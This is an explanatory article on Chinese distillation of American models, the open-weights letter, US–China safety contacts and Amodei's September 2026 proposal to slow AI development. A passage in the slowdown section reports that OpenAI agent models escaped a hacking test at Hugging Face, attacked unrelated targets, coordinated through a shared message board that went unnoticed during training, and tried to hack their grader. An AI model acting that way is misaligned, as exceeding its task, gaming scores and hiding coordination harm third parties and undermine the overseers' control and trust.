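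In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 model, tried to estimate the benefit of distillation. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect and were probably the work of a small team. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. The two companies' data could meaningfully improve a model in post-training, when developers turn a raw model into a useful product.

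Lambert still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor, for two reasons. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse, and working out why is a research problem in itself. Also, the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers cannot replace them. A lab with few chips can therefore save some compute by distilling Claude, but it still needs a lot of its own.

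Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and used to sit on OpenAI's board, reached a similar view. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. But she said public information did not show how much they gained, and she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Stealing a whole model requires the file containing its weights, which distillation does not provide. Distillation mostly produces training data, which lets a lab shorten or skip some stages of development. Toner also worried that filters strict enough to stop distillation would block some legitimate customers, and that a company preoccupied with distillation might neglect hackers and disloyal employees, who can take much more.

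The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a stronger claim on September 8, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running distillation campaigns since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop quotes them as saying that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, although they accepted that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

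The agencies may have intelligence that Toner and Lambert lack. But the figures in these reports give only a vague measure of how much the labs took, and don't measure how much they gained from it. Lambert's estimate for two of the six companies was already well over a hundred billion tokens. The public evidence that the copying was deliberate and large is much stronger than the public evidence that Chinese AI is built on it.

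Stopping distillation would widen the American lead considerably if it were the core of Chinese development. If it is a useful shortcut, stopping it would slow Chinese labs somewhat and raise their expenses, and Washington would have less reason to accept side effects such as restrictions on open models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to settle how much distillation contributes before adding restrictions.

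### The replies

The most common reply to the accusations is that all AI companies copy one another. Under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said that AI companies generally distill one another's models and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology, according to TechRound. This was awkward for the American side because Yusuf Mahmood, an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, had told Congress in written testimony that xAI was among the companies accusing Chinese labs. Critics also think Anthropic is badly placed to complain about copying. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* mentions the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

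These criticisms of the companies' consistency are fair, but they do not make the accusations false. They also do not address the fake accounts, which the labs evidently used because they expected the companies to refuse them as customers.

The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended distillation. When the White House raised the accusations in a memo on April 23, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called them "entirely baseless", according to The Peninsula. On July 27, after American officials had threatened sanctions, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said in a longer statement that the allegations lacked any factual basis. It accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and double standards, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* points out the tension between denying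 that Chinese companies distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible only if Chinese labs are an exception to a common practice that the ministry considers harmless.

The charge of double standards overlooks whether a model's developer permits others to learn from it. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developers could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi because Moonshot publishes it openly. The terms for GPT and Claude prohibit the same use. Learning from an openly published model is therefore different from what Anthropic says Moonshot did.

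In September the ministry tried to answer this point by criticizing the terms. Its reply to the three agencies appears in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that helps models learn from one another, and said that some American companies abuse their market position by imposing unfair terms such as broad geographic restrictions. Chinese developers have no lawful way to buy Claude, but lifting the geographic limits would not end the dispute, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also prohibit customers elsewhere from using their models to train competing ones. The ministry offered to discuss the subject in the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

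### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of software that users see. K3 also placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader text ranking and cost roughly 40% less. Moonshot said it would publish the model's weights on July 27.

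Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Because of the shutdown in June, the public had been able to use Fable for less than three weeks before K3 appeared. Judging by how fast MiniMax had moved, Moonshot could have gathered a lot of data in that time, but most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, perhaps partly from older Claude models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more careful, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

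The administration said it did not object to open models or ordinary distillation. But Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole technology through covert distillation. Listing a company would in effect cut off Americans' access to its models unless they had a licence. Thousands of American businesses and researchers were by then interested in cheap open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese.

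OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups pushed back on July 24 with a letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed later that weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories as of August 2, and Anthropic was not among them.

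Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open weights without mentioning China. Its signatories argued that open weights give start-ups and universities access to advanced AI, stop customers from becoming dependent on one supplier, and let many more people look for flaws. They admitted that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, but thought that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

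More surprisingly, the signatories defended distillation. They called it a widely used technique and part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". OpenAI signed the letter five months after complaining to Congress about DeepSeek. It could do so because the signatories went on to condemn "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" and recommend targeted legal remedies. They did not say what makes an effort unlawful, and the law does not clearly settle it. Toner described the Chinese labs' conduct as a breach of contract and thought it might also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Nvidia and OpenAI could therefore both sign the letter and still disagree about whether Moonshot's conduct was unlawful.

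China's commerce ministry soon drew on the letter in its July 27 statement, noting that large American multinationals had called distillation a widely used industry technique. The ministry did not mention what the companies had written about unlawful extraction.

### Amodei's alternatives to a ban

Anthropic's refusal to sign led some people to accuse it of wanting to ban open-weight models. Amodei replied in a July 27 post on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

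He thought that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would miss both of the dangers that worried him most. The first, as in his January essay, is an authoritarian government with stronger AI than the United States. Whether American companies use Chinese models is irrelevant to this, and the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security services. The second danger is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, and such a person is unlikely to be running a legitimate American business. Amodei proposed three other measures:

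1. **Chip controls.** The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as Anthropic had long argued.
2. **Action on distillation.** Washington should deter industrial-scale campaigns. Amodei thought distillation could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.
3. **Mandatory testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, should go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

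Lambert disagreed with Amodei about how far distillation can take a model. He argued that a student model can occasionally overtake its teacher, and that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. He thought it unlikely but not impossible that Chinese labs would surpass the best American models this way. He agreed with Amodei on chips, and expected limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation, which he thought almost impossible to prevent completely.

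Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its call for targeted action on distillation. He objected mainly to the claim that broad access helps defenders. The signatories had argued mostly from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei argued from biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Both arguments can be right in their own field, which is a good reason to test models for each danger separately, as Amodei wanted.

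David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had defended the order against Fable in June, saw a commercial motive. He had said in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. The day after K3 came out, Sacks again complained of "companies seeking regulatory capture" and argued that American rules would only slow American developers. After Anthropic did not sign the letter, he accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

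Anthropic would certainly gain from some of what Amodei proposed. Action on distillation protects the product it sells, and mandatory tests would be hardest on developers who publish weights, since they cannot withdraw a model if a danger emerges later. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but he opposed it, even though it was the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, signed. Anthropic had very little to lose by signing and would have avoided a week of criticism, so its refusal is poor evidence for Sacks's charge. Its proposals for regulation are better evidence, though a company that sincerely feared catastrophe might make the same ones.

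Amodei was more hopeful about China when discussing the testing proposal than in the rest of his post. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thought limited cooperation might be possible on preventing AI-made biological weapons. In January he had made this an exception to his scepticism about working with other governments, and he now connected it to testing powerful models before release.

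Amodei would need Beijing's help, as the case of K3 had just shown. On July 23, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found its hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. If the institutes had found something alarming, they could only have asked Moonshot to wait, whereas the Chinese government could have ordered it to. Amodei did not suggest what Washington might offer in return for Beijing's help, beyond the shared interest in preventing an attack. On the day his post appeared, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" if the United States punished Chinese companies over distillation.

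## What happened when companies met Chinese experts

American AI companies have also met Chinese experts in person, usually in private. Journalists have reported three such contacts: two rounds of talks in Geneva in 2023, a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, and a Chinese safety group's visit to OpenAI in October 2026. Most public information about the meetings comes from a few people who attended or heard about them afterwards, many of whom had reasons to present events in a particular way.

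How much a company gives away depends on the kind of contact. If it shares a model, by providing an account or the weights, the other side can use the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. If it shares safety methods, such as ways of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the other side can make its own models safer, but may also learn something about making them more capable. If the two sides only exchange views, the company gives up little more than its employees' time and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. A company can therefore support dialogue with China without letting Chinese organisations use its models.

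### Geneva, 2023

On January 11, 2024, the Financial Times revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, had sent staff to meet Chinese experts in Geneva the previous July and October. These talks were separate from the official US–China meeting on AI in the same city in May 2024. The Shaikh Group, which mediates in conflict regions such as the Middle East, convened the talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The companies sent scientists and policy experts, who met people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. Governments knew about the talks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, so they were mainly secret from the public.

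The big Chinese AI companies of the time, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part in the talks. Google DeepMind received a briefing on them but did not join, according to DailyAI. Tsinghua professors can explain Chinese policy to Americans and take ideas back to officials in Beijing, but they cannot change how ByteDance tests a model.

The participants discussed the misuse of AI, the harm it might do to society and possible countermeasures. Firstpost (2024) lists the spread of misinformation among their shared concerns. Participants also saw the talks as a way to encourage investment in safety research. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that anyone offered access to a model or explained unpublished safety methods.

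The Financial Times reported that policy ideas from the Geneva talks contributed to the UN Security Council's discussion of AI that July and the Bletchley Park summit in November, and that the participants planned further meetings on technical questions. No agreement or joint research project is known to have followed. The talks may well have contributed ideas to the summit, but many other experts were discussing the same ideas that year, so the talks' own influence is impossible to measure.

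OpenAI's presence fitted Altman's public statements. A month before the July round, he had asked Chinese researchers to help with alignment. But the talks did not lead OpenAI to open its products to China, and the following summer it cut off the Chinese developers who had been using its API.

### The request for Mythos in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, hosted a closed Track II dialogue in Singapore. That month Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model, only to selected partners. At the meeting, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. The New York Times first reported the request in May, and TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises the story.

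TelecomLive does not name the representative or the think tank, or explain what "access" meant. The representative may have wanted an account like those of Anthropic's partners, so that Chinese security teams could look for flaws in their own systems. Asking for the weights would have been a much bigger request, since anyone who had them could run the model without Anthropic seeing how they used it. A smaller request would have been for Anthropic to search Chinese software itself and report any flaws to the makers, but that would not have required access.

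American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. They may have had intelligence showing this, but they made none public, and "almost certainly" suggests that they were inferring it. The inference is reasonable. Most Chinese think tanks have ties to the state, and their scholars often need permission to attend meetings abroad. Governments also use Track II meetings to try out requests they would rather not make officially, because they can disown them afterwards. But an ambitious scholar who had permission to attend might have asked for a particular model without being told to.

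Members of the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the exchange, but the two governments still planned talks of their own. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in other Track II meetings, reports that a US Treasury official said on April 24 that AI would be on the agenda for the Trump–Xi summit in May. Mythos helps explain both the alarm and the planned talks. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks the model persuaded the Trump administration to take AI safety seriously, after a year in which senior officials had mocked the subject.

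The Chinese side had a defensive reason to want Mythos. Anthropic had said that most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched or within the period in which researchers keep them confidential. Software makers in China could therefore be running programs with serious flaws that only Anthropic and a few others knew about. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August, Chinese officials privately feared someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. In May, though, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, had heard from some contacts that officials were treating Mythos as just another cyber problem, and from others that they seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

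But if Anthropic gave a Chinese bank an account to find flaws in its own systems, an intelligence agency could use the same account to find flaws in an American bank's. Anthropic could watch the requests, but it couldn't control what users did with the answers. It had other reasons to refuse. Its rules already barred Chinese customers, and two months before Singapore it had accused three Chinese labs of distilling its models. It was also withholding Mythos from nearly all its American customers, so it would probably have refused an unknown European think tank too.

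The refusal could only have a temporary effect. Amodei told CNBC that spring that Chinese AI might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. The restricted release was meant to allow time for patching software, and that is enough time to patch a lot of it. But the patches help China only where Chinese organisations use the same programs as Anthropic's partners and install the updates.

Chinese access to Mythos came up again in June, around the time of the export directive, when a publication reported that officials suspected a Chinese group of having gained access. The publication could not establish what evidence the officials had. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) repeats Anthropic's answer that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. No public evidence connects this suspicion to the request in Singapore, and asking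 openly for access, as the think tank did there, is quite different from obtaining it secretly.

### Concordia AI at OpenAI

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety and promotes international cooperation on it. In October 2026 its representatives visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Politico first reported the visit on November 18, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it.

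The visit was part of a longer American tour. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, spoke at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and attended events around the UN General Assembly. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, said they discussed Chinese research, Chinese worries about safety and whether countries could jointly slow the development of more powerful AI.

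Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know that autumn whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks. Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that Altman and Amodei had both called in September for slower development. Altman's proposed agreement depends on Beijing's answer to the first question.

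Concordia could not give that answer, because it does not speak for the Chinese government and does not train frontier models. It could tell OpenAI's staff what Chinese scientists write and what Chinese companies say they test. That is useful to people who might otherwise rely on American officials and competitors for information about China. But Concordia wants the two countries to cooperate, so it has some reason to emphasise the Chinese researchers who worry most.

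The meeting exposed OpenAI to some political risk, though it committed the company to very little. When the story appeared, the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers were investigating such use. Neither effort concerns safety talks, but a company that receives visitors from Beijing in that political climate can expect questions. On the public evidence, OpenAI received information and exchanged views. Maxwell does not report that OpenAI shared a model or confidential safety methods.

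Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Concordia says it also briefed Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum on its 2023 report about AI safety in China. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment on Concordia, but that does not show that it refused to meet the group.

### Conduct beside public statements

The table sets out what each company is known to have done in these contacts.

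| Company | Sharing a model | Sharing safety methods | Exchanging views |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No known request | Nothing reported | Accepted in Geneva and San Francisco |
| Anthropic | Refused in Singapore | Nothing reported | Accepted in Geneva; attended the Singapore dialogue |
| Cohere | No known request | Nothing reported | Accepted in Geneva |
| Google DeepMind | No known request | Nothing reported | Briefed on Geneva but absent; joined discussions hosted by Concordia |

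Anthropic's actions in Singapore roughly matched its stated positions. It supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, and its staff attended one there. It also withheld Mythos from China, consistent with its wish to keep its most capable models out of the country. Attending the dialogue was, if anything, more open than Amodei's sceptical tone three months earlier suggested.

OpenAI's conduct also matches its statements, but it has faced an easier test. In September its head of national security policy had called communication with China a starting place, Capelouto reported, and the Concordia visit was a form of communication. The visit required none of the things that would make Altman's agreement difficult, such as OpenAI accepting common limits or letting outsiders check its work.

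The two stories differ at least as much because of what the Chinese visitors wanted as because of the companies' policies. A Chinese representative asked Anthropic for its most sensitive model, while Concordia is only known to have offered OpenAI a briefing. OpenAI, like Anthropic, blocks users in China and would very probably have refused a similar request, so the stories don't show that it is more open than Anthropic.

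There were almost certainly other meetings. Geopolitechs describes contacts among think tanks, experts and companies as fairly active while official talks were stalled. Meetings become public when someone talks to a reporter, which people are more likely to do after a dispute than after a routine discussion of testing standards. Three reported contacts therefore can't show how often a company meets Chinese experts, or whether its usual meetings resemble these. The accounts also don't show whether the employees who attended had instructions from their chief executives or went mainly out of professional interest.

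People from Chinese frontier companies are the most noticeable absence. They stayed away from Geneva, and no published account places them in Singapore or at OpenAI's offices. Chinese caution may be part of the reason. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. The delegation had arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. Meeting advisers to a foreign legislature is politically riskier than meeting fellow engineers, so the companies might have answered an invitation from OpenAI differently.

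### Sharing methods without sharing models

None of the three cases shows whether a company would share safety methods with Chinese developers, although specialists see this as the most promising area for cooperation. Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese frontier labs test for extreme risks far less thoroughly than American ones. He said this is partly because Chinese labs have so many government rules to follow that they do little voluntary testing, while American labs have few rules and have put a lot of effort into it. He wants the United States to help improve Chinese testing, because a dangerous Chinese model could hurt Americans too.

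Sharing tests is difficult because a good test can also help a developer make a model more capable. To find out whether a model can break into computers, for example, a lab needs realistic tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts. It could use the same tasks and scores to train the model to break in more often. Sheehan thinks the two sides can still share fairly high-level information about how they test, though he acknowledged that testing experts disagree about this.

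His colleague Scott Singer, who convenes Track II dialogues on AI between the two countries, was more specific about what the two sides could share. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggested discussing how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He would not let either side explain how it tries to get models to reveal sensitive data, or pass on specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wanted the US government to consult frontier companies about what is safe to disclose, while remembering that they have their own interests.

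Singer saw a better basis for such talks than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's findings. This is compatible with Sheehan's account, since one institute can be well ahead of the commercial labs around it.

Companies also share some methods with China by publishing them. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for deception and other bad behaviour, which Chinese labs can download as easily as anyone else. Private meetings would be most useful when a method is too sensitive to publish in full, or when engineers need to explain why a test gave a misleading result.

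Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations or red-team exercises could let American agencies collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies, according to Geopolitechs. They would probably not accept foreigners inspecting a model's weights, code or training data. If each country instead ran an agreed test on its own models at home, neither would have to allow inspections, but each would have to take the other's word for the results.

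## The September 2026 proposal to slow AI development

Employees of American AI companies revived the idea of a slowdown in a July 2026 petition. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into a three-step plan, and by the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back some of their own training. That autumn, after their companies had been arguing about a slowdown for months, American researchers asked Concordia AI whether China might slow down alongside the United States. Amodei thinks a worldwide slowdown needs China, but his plan offers Beijing very little for joining.

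### A petition from inside the companies

Calls to slow AI go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later.

The July 2026 petition came from people who build the models at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. A copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the petition as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is a smaller request than a pause. A company can work out how it would slow down, and how outsiders would verify it, before deciding whether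 to.

The signatories had some influence over their employers, because AI companies compete hard for experienced researchers, but they had none over the Chinese government. Their petition is therefore good evidence that many employees would accept a slowdown, but it doesn't indicate whether China would join one.

The pressure grew on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His first post had 172 million views by the time Mok (2026) wrote *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation.

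### What changed Amodei's mind

In January, Amodei thought it was impossible to slow AI development substantially, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) introduces his September essay as a change of course. Amodei gives two reasons for the change.

One is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. He writes that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models are increasingly able to build the next generation of models. OpenAI is also worried about this process, known as recursive self-improvement. If each new model helps produce its successor sooner, developers have less time to study it before a stronger one replaces it.

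The other is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and Amodei stresses how they behaved as a group. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that the company noticed this only after the break-in.

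The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is as badly aligned as this one could take over the entire internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is his personal judgement about how fast capabilities are growing, and it assumes that developers will not have fixed the underlying fault by then. He wants them to have more time to fix it. He does not see the problem as OpenAI's alone, because other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

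Amodei also says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

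### Evaluators in the office and an agreement among democracies

The plan's first step is for each frontier company to give embedded evaluators from an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, continuous access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other companies.

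Evaluators make a promised slowdown believable by giving a company a way to prove that it has held back a model, though they do not slow development by themselves. Puel credits Anthropic with being the first AI company to commit to such measures without waiting for others, but calls the measures modest. By November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and the chief executives of several AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends similar steps.

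Next, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks. In September, Amodei suggested that companies could either cap the compute they spend on making models more capable or hold back any model that passes a capability threshold before its safeguards are good enough. He warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competitors who agree to delay their products can break antitrust law, even if the delay is for safety.

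### What the third step asks of China

Amodei's last step is for democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate, "to the extent this is possible", paying close attention to how hard it is to verify that everyone complies. Anthropic could begin with embedded evaluators on its own, but this step depends on governments.

Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", which he called by far the most advanced autocracy in AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Chinese officials and state media attacked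 Amodei's essay within two days.

Amodei wants both because of a rule that Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, takes from the essay. Companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects could overtake them. In May, Anthropic had estimated that the American lead was "at least several months", well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. To get that much time under his rule, he needs either a longer lead, which he expects chip controls to provide, or a Chinese slowdown to match the American one.

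Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. First, Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, a risk he says American companies are carefully preventing. Second, if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Chinese labs may well be less careful, since they publish less about their safety testing. But the worst loss of control he describes in the essay, the Hugging Face incident, happened at an American company, and he admits that Anthropic has had smaller incidents. This casts doubt on his claim that American companies are preventing the risk.

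Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked the Associated Press "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to compute. Amodei has a partial answer, because a government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to slow down even if it gets nothing in return. But China has often demanded looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI, and Amodei rules out that concession before any talks begin.

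Verification is another difficulty. China would probably not accept foreign evaluators embedded in companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. Chinese evaluators could do the job instead, but then the US government would have to trust them.

Washington has since acted more on the restrictions than on the slowdown. The November 19 chip rule addresses remote access, much as Amodei had asked, but the two governments have not announced any agreement to slow AI development.

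### How the rest of the industry responded

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AI as capable as people is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. His endorsement did not commit xAI to anything, and it did not mention China, although he had called Chinese participation essential before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

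Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. It had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen the safeguards. He then published a longer reply, which Kanchwala describes in detail in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman wanted to avoid both people losing control to AI and a few people or companies using AI to gain extraordinary power. He wrote that no single country or lab should be able to build up outsized power. That principle would restrain the United States as well as China, and it resembles the agreement he had outlined to Fortune just before Amodei's essay appeared.

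Altman accepted that pacing means going more slowly than a company could, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He liked the idea of independent auditors. He also disclosed that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

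Altman was less worried than Amodei about the legal obstacles, and thought companies could start building public confidence without new legislation or an antitrust exemption. He thought government help was most clearly needed internationally, so he discussed China in his reply, though his most specific ideas about it were still those in the Fortune interview.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" so that alignment could keep up, which supports Amodei's aim but does not address how to deal with China. Demis Hassabis also backed the call. Given his view in January that a pause by the West alone would be no use, his support implies that China would need to take part, even when he does not mention it.

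Nvidia's Jensen Huang was the most prominent executive on the other side. He and Amodei had disagreed about China and open-source AI all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In June 2025 Huang had already told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang has also argued for years that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology.

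Nvidia has a large financial interest in this dispute. A ban on chip sales to China deprives it of customers there, and the cap on research compute that Amodei suggested in September would reduce demand from American customers. But Huang's argument about dependence deserves to be considered on its merits, because Chinese programmers did turn towards Chinese open models around the time of new chip controls.

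### Would a slowdown help China?

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said at a public event that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". President Trump also played down the idea of a slowdown, saying the day after Amodei's essay that the United States was leading China.

Bessent was predicting China's response to an offer the United States had not made. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argued that the administration had an obligation to try a serious dialogue with China on pacing, since nobody knew how either government would respond. Bessent discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng less than two weeks after his remark. The two governments' announcements afterwards concerned incidents and further talks.

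Bessent's objection also applies better to a pause than to Amodei's plan, under which training would continue. Both think a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they disagree about how much of the American lead Washington can safely give up for the sake of caution.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, doubts the premise that Bessent and Amodei share. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it means to lead in AI, because one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Producing drones, for example, also requires finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and maintaining supply lines. He would judge a lead by what it lets one side do to the other, such as break into weapons systems the other cannot defend.

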